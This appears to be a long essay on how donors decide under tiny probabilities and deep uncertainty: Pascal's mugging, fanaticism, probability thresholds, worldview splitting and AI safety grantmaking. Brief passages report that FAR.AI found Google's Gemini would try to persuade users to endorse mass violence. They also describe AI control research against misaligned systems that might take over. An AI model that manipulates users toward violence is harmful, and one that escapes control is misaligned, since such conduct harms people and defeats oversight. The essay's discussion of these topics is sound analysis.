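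Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that the price of one more pint will keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory open, and that its vaccine will stop a plague from wiping out humanity. The younger Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early anyway, but a 99% discount still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the mugger mistakenly says 200).

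The mugger then points out that every action slightly changes the chance of extinction. Driving to one grocery shop rather than another might cause a collision with a diplomat about to conclude a peace treaty. Someone who maximises expected value would have to choose shops by their effect on extinction risk, because even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 10^16, outweighs price and convenience.

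In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a chance of a large enough payoff to a certain modest good, however small the chance. A donor who takes a one-in-a-billion gamble isn't necessarily a fanatic, since they might refuse a one-in-10^30 chance of any payoff. But anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is a fanatic, because a larger payoff can always make up for a smaller probability.

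### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a 99.8% chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth, so each looks well worth it. The person makes 50,000 trades, ends up with a ticket that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

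Suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can outweigh any slight fall in the probability of winning it. The devil can then always offer a trade that improves on the current ticket, and enough of these trades make the probability as small as he likes. If "better than" is transitive, so that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket is better than the first. That conclusion is fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must either refuse one of the devil's trades, however much he adds to the prize, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

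This does not settle the donor's choice. If each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the chance by 0.1%, it takes about 20,700 trades to get from certainty to one in a billion, and the prize is then about 10^20,700 lives. If the prize grew from 1,000 lives to only 10^16 over the same number of trades, the devil would be offering about 0.14% more lives each time for a 0.1% lower chance. Refusing one of those trades hardly seems timid. The donor can accept that some prize would justify a one-in-a-billion gamble and still think that 10^16 lives is too few.

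Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to something worse. Suppose a donor would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a gamble with some tiny probability of success, however large the prize. The donor cares about the total value of the world, which under either option includes the largely unknown value of people's lives in the ancient Indus Valley. If the donor's uncertainty about that value is wide enough, a gamble with a large enough prize is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It is hard to deny that such a gamble is better.

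If historians found out exactly how well those people lived, the donor would add the same known amount to both options. That shouldn't change their ranking, so the donor would return to the safe option whatever the historians found. The donor therefore has to choose the gamble today while knowing that any finding would reverse the choice.

The proof requires extremely wide uncertainty. For 1,000 lives and a chance of one in a billion, Wilkinson's condition requires a fat-tailed distribution with a spread of about a trillion lives, far more than have ever been lived in the Indus Valley. He cites Tarsney's suggestion that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets could be wide enough. A donor whose uncertainty has thin tails does not face the contradiction.

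Wilkinson also distrusts the feeling that tiny chances are negligible, because people have the same feeling about much larger chances. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Accepting fanaticism has its own problems. If a tiny chance of a huge finite payoff beats any sure thing, then the same chance of an infinite payoff does too. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a fanatic must care about infinite payoffs above everything else. A fanatical donor would choose between AI research and bed nets based on which was slightly more likely to produce infinite happiness. They also show that a fanatic can face a gamble that is better than any of its possible prizes, and so would give back whatever they won to play again.

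The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel declines to choose between these problems. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he responds to the devil's tickets by saying that decision theory is a tool that breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. The donor then needs some other way to tell when decision theory has become unreliable.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

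In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. Otherwise, he argues, in some cases they will almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. With a threshold of one in a million, the donor chooses to save the 1,000 lives, the mugger gets nothing, and the younger Pascal is free to choose where he shops.

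The threshold creates a sudden jump in how much a chance counts. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a donor must still give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, even though that chance is barely above the threshold. And a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives counts for less than a chance just above it of creating one life.

The simple rule also depends on how finely people describe an outcome. "Humanity survives" covers countless possible histories, each with a tiny probability, so someone who listed them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extreme ends except to break ties, but the jump remains.

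Ignoring chances below a threshold can also lead people to pay for nothing. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a donor holds a ticket that saves 10^16 lives if two draws both succeed, the first with a chance of 10% and the second with a chance of two in a million. The combined chance is two in ten million, so the donor treats the ticket as worthless and pays a small fee to swap it for one that saves 1,000 lives if the first draw succeeds. If that draw succeeds, the original ticket's chance rises to two in a million, which is above the threshold, so the donor pays again to swap back. If it fails, both tickets are worthless. Either way, the donor has paid fees and ended up no better off than if they had kept the original ticket.

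Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule of ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

### Planning for mistakes about small probabilities

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to decide in advance how to answer muggers, allowing for the errors he will make when he meets one. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, the other half have a 10^-20 chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Each mugger asks Pascal to estimate the chance that he is honest, then offers a prize that makes the deal look 50% better than fair by that estimate.

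Whatever Pascal guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. If he guesses the higher figure, the offer is worth three-quarters of his wallet, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem most honest and pay the ones who seem least honest.

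In a more realistic version, Pascal's prior centres on 10^-16 with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and his estimates are subject to an error of three orders. Russell calculates that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225, which is enough for him to refuse a hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. Even this protection is doubtful, because with the same inputs the usual formula for the mean of a log-normal distribution gives an average chance of about 3 × 10^-12, slightly above the estimate. Any such discount is also finite, so a mugger can overcome it by promising more.

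### Limiting value, and avoiding risk

Another response is to deny that value can grow without limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion lives, the donor's gamble is worth less than 1,000 lives. With a ceiling of ten billion lives, it is worth at most ten.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example of how putting a ceiling on value can lead to a bad choice. Someone chooses between two bets on a coin toss. On heads, the first bet gives 10^10 years of happy life and the second gives 10^80. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and the person turns down the chance of 10^80 years.

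A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes present choices depend on distant events. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would be worth almost nothing. A floor under bad outcomes is even harder to accept, since an extra year of suffering seems to matter no less however much suffering there has already been.

A donor can instead be averse to risk, preferring a sure good to a gamble with the same average. Suppose the donor values outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving 1,000 lives for certain then scores about 32, while a 10^-9 chance of saving 10^16 lives scores 10^-9 × 10^8 = 0.1, so the donor takes the 1,000 lives. But the donor prefers the gamble once the prize exceeds 10^21 lives. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory adjusts the probabilities instead of the payoffs, and a donor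 who squares each probability reaches the same break-even point of 10^21. Moderate risk aversion therefore only raises the prize a mugger has to offer. To rule out every offer, the value of extra lives would have to fall off so fast that it amounts to a ceiling, with the same odd results.

For a real project, the answer also depends on what the donor wants to avoid. A donor who hates wasting money will avoid long shots, but one who fears the worst outcomes for the world has a reason to pay for protection against extinction.

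### Twelve projects under different attitudes to risk

In 2023, Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested these attitudes on twelve hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. She counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, so the model has no astronomical payoffs. The projects differ in their chance of having any effect (20% or 90%), the chance that an effect is good (55% or 90%), and the size of a harmful effect relative to a good one. A successful project removes between 0.5 and 1,000 basis points of risk per $1 billion, depending on the scenario.

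For a donor with no aversion to risk, bed nets produce 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Campaigns to free hens from cages produce the equivalent of 1,132 human years per $1,000 on Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer or flourish, but only 73 if hens count for much less. Work to reduce existential risk produces 13 years per $1,000 in the most cautious scenario and up to 844 in the scenarios Duffy considers plausible or at least possible. To be ten times as good as bed nets, a project has to reduce existential risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, in expectation. The example grant would meet that threshold, since 0.05 basis points for $10 million is 5 per $1 billion.

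The table gives scores in powers of ten per $1,000, so 2 means a gain of 100 units and −2 means a loss of 100. The middle columns are for two groups of donors. The first group, scored under two formulas, dislikes the risk that their money does nothing or causes harm. The second dislikes the risk that their money raises the probability of catastrophe or fails to lower it.

| Project | No risk aversion | Dislikes no effect or harm, first formula | Same, second formula | Dislikes not lowering the risk, or raising it | Fears the worst outcomes |
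|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: 11% likely to help, small effect | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Scenario 4: 81% likely to help, small effect | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Scenario 7: 81% likely to help, medium effect | 2.9 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 9: 11% likely to help, large effect | 2.9 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Cage-free campaigns, hens count for more | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
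| Cage-free campaigns, hens count for less | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Scenarios 7 and 9 are about equally good in expectation. But scenario 9 has a 9% chance of raising the risk and an 80% chance of doing nothing, and it is much worse than keeping the money under every attitude in the middle columns. The value of bed nets and hen campaigns hardly changes, because they are much more likely to achieve something.

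Duffy says the two formulas give approximately the same results, but scenario 7 is better than doing nothing under only one of them. She also writes that fear of the worst outcomes raises the value of existential-risk work relative to other causes, but in her table scenario 7 falls from 44 times as good as bed nets to about six times. The inputs favour existential-risk work in some respects, since every project does good in expectation and a harmful effect is never larger than a good one. A donor who dislikes waste or harm should still conclude from the model that the chance of having any good effect can matter as much as the expected reduction in risk.

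### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

Whether funding AI safety resembles paying a mugger depends on which probability one has in mind.

| Question | Figure for the example grant |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction if nobody funds the grant? | 5% |
| Will the grant prevent it? | 5 in a million |
| If humanity survives, will its future be astronomically large? | 5% |

A 5% risk is far more likely than the payoff in Pascal's mugging, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is far above any probability that people propose to ignore. A government deciding whether to have an AI policy at all faces probabilities of this size.

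The donor's chance of making the difference is much smaller. If the case for the grant also depends on a future of 10^16 lives, both the second and third answers must be yes, which has a probability of one in 4 million. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million would disregard those future lives but still count the one in 200,000 chance of saving everyone now alive, which is worth 41,000 lives in expectation. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the donor would give the grant no value and choose the health charities.

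People on both sides sometimes make arguments that don't address the question. Experts put the risk at several per cent, but a single grant could still be a long shot. The absurdity of multiplying by 10^52 future lives doesn't refute a case that counts only the living. Some arguments do depend on a tiny chance of a vast future. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* quotes a writer who assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to a technology that doubles the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, and gets an expected population well above 10^52. That reasoning is close to Pascal's mugging however likely an AI catastrophe is.

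### One grant in a large field

Suppose a thousand donors each fund a programme like the example grant, and the effects add up, so that together they lower the risk by half a percentage point. If each donor dismisses a chance of 5 in a million as negligible, none of them gives, and humanity loses a protection that all of them would have wanted. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but a candidate whose supporters all stayed at home for that reason would lose.

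Wilkinson makes a related point against Monton, who argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if all of them maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* disputes the seat belt example, which Greaves and MacAskill offer as proof that acting on one-in-a-million chances can be sensible. A driver can add up the risk over many journeys and adopt a policy for the total, which isn't tiny. Wearing a belt therefore doesn't show that it is reasonable to make a single sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance, as the donor would with a single grant.

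A thousand grants against the same catastrophe do not average out as a thousand independent gambles would, because all the donors share one result. There is a 99.5% chance that their whole effort, costing $10 billion, makes no difference to whether humanity survives. Wilkinson's reply works best when people take many unrelated long shots, such as different medical research projects.

Still, a threshold that rejects each grant separately but accepts all of them together is a poor guide for any one donor. It helps to ask what would happen if many more people gave. If a million people each bought the stranger in the pub a pint, the chance of saving humanity would still be about one in a quadrillion, because every pint depends on the same implausible story. A million times as much money for safety research could make a real difference, provided that the research works at all. Estimates of how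 much the AI safety field has reduced the risk so far range from two percentage points to a sceptic's 0.001. If the higher estimate is right, the donor is joining an effort with a fair chance of mattering, but if the lower one is right, all the field's work so far had only a one-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, and one grant adds a small fraction of that.

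## Reaching a verdict by qualitative judgement

A donor who doesn't trust the estimate that the example grant would save 41,000 lives still has to decide whether to make the grant. Grantmakers have developed several procedures for making such decisions without relying on one formula alone.

### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell, uses "cluster thinking" to mean weighing several perspectives, as in his example of the vaccination charity and the space charity. Perspectives get more weight if they are robust, meaning that their conclusions would probably survive more information and more thought. In his account, making a larger claim doesn't give a weakly supported argument more influence. If someone argues on poor evidence that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting poverty, the argument counts no more than if they had said ten times.

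Karnofsky doesn't put numbers on the weights, but a donor considering the example grant could do it like this.

| Perspective | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of 41,000 lives against 2,000 | Grant | 1 |
| Many AI researchers take the danger seriously | Grant | 2 |
| Trials show that the health programmes work | Charities | 3 |
| Nobody can show that similar research has lowered the risk | Charities | 1 |

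The charities win by four to three. The score stays the same if the donor counts future generations and the estimate rises to 50 billion lives. But if a second team reaches a similar estimate by a different method, the donor might raise the estimate's weight from 1 to 3, and the grant would win by five to four. Karnofsky likewise advises anyone arguing with a cluster thinker to make the argument less uncertain instead of making its conclusion larger.

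Karnofsky defends the limit with the case of someone who is drunk, knows it, and has just thought of what seems like an excellent reason to jump from a height. A firm rule against strange and drastic actions would protect this person, whereas discounting the benefits by some percentage wouldn't, because they would be choosing the percentage while drunk. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone should be a little wary of their own reasoning. He therefore treats conventional wisdom as one of the perspectives, so an unusual conclusion needs stronger support.

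He also points to forecasting systems that combine several models. If one model gave an answer 10 billion times larger than the others, the programmers would look for a mistake in the code. Unlike forecasters, though, a donor who wants to prevent extinction can't check combined predictions against results.

Limiting the weight of any one perspective deliberately makes the donor insensitive to scale. Karnofsky accepts that the limit can give "this charity seems better run" as much influence as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which looks strange, and he recommends explicit calculation to counteract this. The result also depends on how the donor divides up the evidence. Someone who counts a survey of AI researchers and public warnings by the same researchers as two perspectives gives that group's opinion double weight.

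### Scoring importance, neglectedness and tractability

Before choosing a project, many grantmakers choose a field by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable, meaning how easily more work would make progress. These questions can be combined into an exact formula:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

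The first factor is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness, since a dollar is a larger share of a small budget. If the baseline risk is 5%, removing all of it would save 410 million of the people now alive in expectation, or 4.1 million for each 1% of the problem. Suppose the field spends $1 billion, so the example grant adds 1% to its resources, and suppose that 1% more money removes 0.01% of the risk, the figure Jones finds plausible as a minimum. The grant then saves

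4.1 million × 0.01 × 1 = 41,000 lives,

the same as the estimate from the chain of guesses about discovery and adoption.

Grantmakers who don't want to estimate these quantities can score each factor from 1 to 5 and add the scores. The totals rank fields in the same order as the formula only if one point represents the same multiple on every scale, such as ten times as important or ten times as neglected, and few scoring sheets would meet this condition.

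A high score for neglectedness can also mislead, because people may be avoiding a problem that nobody knows how to solve. All the scores describe a field, so the donor can't use them to judge whether the example grant is one of the better projects in it.

### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Fields that look excellent on one set of beliefs can look worthless on another. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against cages could add a year's worth of hen life for one cent, while bed nets added a year of human life for about $100. Someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life should therefore consider the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bed nets, while someone who thinks hens don't matter morally should consider the campaigns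 worthless. Hardly any view makes the campaigns and bed nets about equally good.

Karnofsky recommends putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible, instead of putting all the money behind the one with the highest expected value. He roughly estimates that, because of diminishing returns, ten times as much money in a field like AI risk or animal welfare might do only twice as much good.

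Suppose a funder has ten equal shares to divide among ten worldviews. One share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, and giving all ten shares to one worldview does only twice as much good as giving it one. Giving everything to the best worldview then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while giving one share to each does 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating the money is better only when a share does more than nine times as much good under the best worldview as under each of the others.

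Estimates that count future generations often imply advantages far larger than nine, and Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. His calculation therefore helps only a funder who has already decided not to take such estimates literally. He says he tends to see the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value, and links this to cluster thinking.

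He has another argument that needs no common unit. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. By his figures for diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could otherwise achieve, and the others would gain far more.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for work on the long-term future. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* explains that each worldview would have its own budget and its own standard for grants. To set the budgets, interested staff might each fill in the key inputs, discuss their differences and take medians. Taking a median makes more sense for disagreements about costs than for moral questions such as whether hens matter.

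Diminishing returns give a donor with $10 million little reason to split the money. In a field that spends $1 billion, the last dollar of a $10 million grant does almost as much good as the first. The donor might still split the money because the two kinds of good seem impossible to compare.

### How two funders justified their grants

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds programmes that bring people into AI safety and related fields, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In a published case for this work, a member of the team first argues that a researcher can almost double their lifetime effect by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life.

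To show that such persuasion is possible, in 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Of the 329, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, by 20%.

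The team member acknowledges the survey's biases. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was evaluating. Respondents may also have thought of the team's grantees because they knew who was asking. Most of the effects date from 2020 to 2022.

The survey also covers only people who were already in these careers or close to them, so it can't show how many others attended the same programmes and went on to do something else. Those who named an influence might have had the same career without it. One person who gave a testimonial guessed that friends at Oxford had made them take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, though this also led to a helpful fellowship. The multiplier argument assumes a gain of a whole career, but six months is about 1% of a forty-year career.

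AI safety training programmes could compare their participants with rejected applicants. An evaluation specialist who recently examined 17 such programmes found that none had published such a comparison, although all of them score their applicants and have their contact details.

The case for capacity building also includes statements of support from four people who don't do this work. Two are colleagues at Coefficient Giving, and the other two work together at a research organisation. They know the field well, but they probably formed many of their views in the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be. The team member admits having no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct research, gives no estimate of how much risk an extra researcher removes, and argues from an overall impression that capacity building's benefits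 have outweighed its harms.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) instead justifies five grants by pointing to gaps that others had left and to moments when money would matter most.

| Recipient | Amount | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | The EU AI Office lacks tests for AI systems that manipulate people |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | The same office needs measures of manipulation before its powers begin in August |
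| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Researchers can't compare test results from different AI developers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Political support for Britain's AI safety institutions is weakening |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | About 130 organisations respond separately to each major event |

The evidence for the first grant is quite specific. FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests, and Gemini's compliance with such requests fell by more than 50 percentage points. Gemini is widely used, and Founders Pledge can reasonably expect more such changes from the same team's work.

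But a funding gap doesn't show how much good the money would do. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate the probability that the EU would otherwise have obtained the tests in time, or that the tests would prevent a catastrophe. It also argues that defending Britain's institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them, but doesn't estimate either cost or the chance that a $100,000 campaign would save them. After the August deadline, outsiders can at least check whether the EU's office received the tests and used them.

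### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (September 2025), Trazzi asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. As an example, he suggested that a $10 million donation might lower extinction risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. If these are percentage points, the reduction is 1 to 10 basis points, or 20 to 200 times the assumed effect of the example grant.

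Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst would have to invent many of the inputs, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the answer. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before working on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes too fast. A type of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. She recalled that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

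Zabel also listed philosophical disagreements, such as how to count future people, that make any comparison with GiveWell's charities difficult. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought a single ranking would fail for this reason. He suggested grouping people's assumptions into a few worldviews and estimating what an extra million dollars would do under each.

Some of the obstacles have nothing to do with whether the estimates are possible. Austin, who works at Manifund, pointed out that the field is small and close-knit, so opinions about organisations spread by word of mouth, and publishing criticism of acquaintances takes a thick skin. Large funders have little reason to publish their analyses, because they will get their money anyway and publication exposes them to criticism. (Manifund later published its ranking of video makers.)

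Dickens nevertheless thinks that rough estimates are underrated, and that people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. An employee of Longview Philanthropy wrote in the same discussion that its staff do use cost-effectiveness estimates when they advise donors. Most donors never see these estimates. Every objection to the estimates, apart from the shortage of time, also applies to an unwritten opinion about which charity is best. For example, readers who would dispute an analyst's inputs would presumably dispute the same beliefs held by a grantmaker if they could see them.

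### Asking several judges

If impressions spread by word of mouth, ten grantmakers who praise the same organisation may all be repeating one person's view. Structured assessment is meant to prevent this. Each judge first rates a project alone on separate criteria, such as the quality of the team, the plan, and the chance that someone else would fund it. The judges then discuss the ratings that differ most before giving an overall verdict. This makes it harder for the first confident speaker to sway everyone, or for an impressive founder to raise the score for a poor plan.

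In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) tested how consistent individual judgements are. He asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair, the researchers estimated how many times as valuable one work was as the other.

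The researchers put the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One judged the best work about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another, Gavin Leech, put the figure at about 4 trillion. Leech justified his intuition that gaps could be this large with what was in effect a small model, comparing a short wiki entry with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The book had 100,000 times as many readers, a subject over 1,000 times as important, and 1,000 times as many new points, which multiply to a factor of 100 billion.

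The researchers' individual estimates were also inconsistent. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those estimates imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Each person spent only an hour or two on the task, and Sempere expects more time would have helped. He notes, however, that this group would influence several million dollars of grants.

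Later that year, six researchers valued nine past grants for Sempere's (2022) *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. They first estimated the grants' relative values by two methods, with each method giving a range they thought 90% likely to contain the true value. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

The group then talked for an hour, and their new estimates mostly agreed. For a grant to study the global politics of AI at Oxford, all six ranges overlapped. But on a scale where participants divided about 100 points among all the grants, one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54. Ranges that wide would overlap with almost any other, and the second includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

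Sempere considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from one another or given in. He suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants. Leech had warned after the first experiment that discussion helps less when some people are more persuasive or have higher status than others. Keeping the ratings from before the discussion would at least show how much each person changed theirs.

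For comparison, Sempere also estimated the effect of the Oxford group step by step. He gave a 12% chance to AGI before 2030, 30% to its being built in Britain, and 90% to DeepMind being the builder. He then supposed that the group had raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. This gives

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.16%, or 16 basis points.

He reported 8.1, apparently because he also multiplied by the original 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he reported 52 basis points, but the ranges he listed average only about 5. He guessed the last input, mainly from the fact that the group's leader had taken a senior role at DeepMind, so even a correctly calculated result deserves little confidence. Still, a reader can find both mistakes because he wrote out the steps. Before the discussion, one participant had judged that the same grant accounted for 71% of the value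 of all nine. That judgement may be excellent, but critics can't check it because it came without any steps.

The results suggest asking judges which of two projects is better, but being much more careful about asking how much better. Knowing which is better would be enough for a grantmaker with a fixed AI budget, but not for a donor choosing between AI research and bed nets.

### When even the sign is unknown

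So far, the judges have disagreed mostly about how much good a project does. Philosophers including Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen have written about a deeper problem called cluelessness. Someone who tries to count all the consequences of an action, however distant, may have no idea whether it does more good than harm.

Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the argument furthest for people trying to improve the long-term future. He starts from unawareness, meaning that many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and those that have are too vague to value precisely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could mean that humanity gets nothing or that it keeps 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes that people in this position use imprecise probabilities, a set of probability distributions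 instead of a single one.

The method first lists the outcomes anyone has thought of, adds a catch-all for the rest, and divides each into more specific versions. For an AI takeover, one probability distribution might give an 80% chance that humanity gets nothing and a 20% chance that it keeps 1%, while another reverses the figures. If keeping 1% is worth a hundredth of the best future, the takeover is worth 0.2% of the best future under the first distribution and 0.8% under the second. DiGiovanni keeps both distributions because he sees no good reason to prefer either or to average them. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

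DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. The chance that such systems take over and settle space might fall by two percentage points because of the research, or rise by one if, for instance, it makes AI companies complacent. He puts the research's effect on the chance of a future shaped by benevolent people between −0.5 and +1 percentage points, so even if only that future had value, the research could be good or bad. He writes that he pulled the exact numbers "out of thin air", and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

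Suppose the programme in the example grant either raises or lowers the risk by 0.05 basis points. The donor can say only that the chance of its lowering the risk is between 40% and 70%. Counting people now alive, the expected result is between 8,200 lives lost and 16,400 lives saved. This differs from finding the grant and the charities equally good. If they were equal, a small bonus, such as an extra $100 for the research, would make the grant the better choice, but here the donor would still be unable to rank them.

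Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable uncertainty is that wide. They don't think a reasonable set of probabilities would include any that put the benefit of work against AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100, or 100 lives for the example grant. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. His conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are, and he and his critics haven't agreed on a way to measure that.

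*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) collects the main objections. MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares have suggested that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that ignorance of the direction isn't evidence of an exact balance. He adds that people discover possibilities in a biased way, so someone keen to act will tend to think of reasons for acting. Greaves has suggested that people who reject precise numbers may simply feel uncomfortable about committing to one. DiGiovanni answers that choosing a number is arbitrary rather than too difficult, because many others would be just as defensible.

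Judging without numbers doesn't solve the problem. Thorstad and Mogensen have suggested that people can choose by rules of thumb instead of estimating expected value. For example, a donor might back able people who work on neglected problems. DiGiovanni objects that a rule like this is a reason to act only if following it tends to improve the total consequences, and nobody has observed total consequences. He raises the same objection to the claim that a thoughtful person's intuitions must be at least slightly better than chance.

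This directly challenges cluster thinking. Karnofsky expects that nobody has thought of most of a donation's effects, and he considers that a reason to trust judgement. In his experience, expert opinion often predicts which conclusion the missing arguments will support, and ordinary moral rules tend to have unexpected good effects. But he gained that experience in situations where people eventually saw at least some of the results, so it is good evidence about whether a charity will be well run but much weaker evidence about whether a research programme will improve the next million years.

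Mogensen and Richard Chappell, another philosopher, have raised the possibility that the argument proves too much. If some actions are obviously better for the world than others, one of its premises must be false, even if nobody can tell which. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can simply see that an action has better total consequences. An online forum's competition for critiques attracted 76 essays, but the judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

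DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about the distant future. He also notes that if it is legitimate to set aside the effects one is clueless about, there is arguably a case for favouring causes with nearer results. If those effects must be counted, the same uncertainty applies to bed nets, because saving a child also changes the distant future in ways nobody can predict.

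A donor who sets those effects aside and counts only people now alive has an easier question to answer. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the example grant beats the health charities when its chance of helping is above about 52%. The donor needs good reasons to rule out anything lower, but not a precise probability. A range of 55% to 90% would be enough, while a range of 40% to 70% would not, because it includes chances below 52%.

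## How models and judgement compare where outcomes are known

Nobody can check whether a verdict on the example grant was right, because nobody will see what would have happened without it. In other fields, people have compared predictions with results, and some researchers have tested formulas directly against experts. Which method did better depended on the conditions, and most of the conditions that helped either one are missing for AI catastrophe.

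### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Each compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, for outcomes such as whether a released prisoner would reoffend or how well a student would do on a course. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in all but one study.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. The formulas kept their advantage however experienced the experts were. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews,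 which should worry grantmakers who rely on meeting a project's founder.

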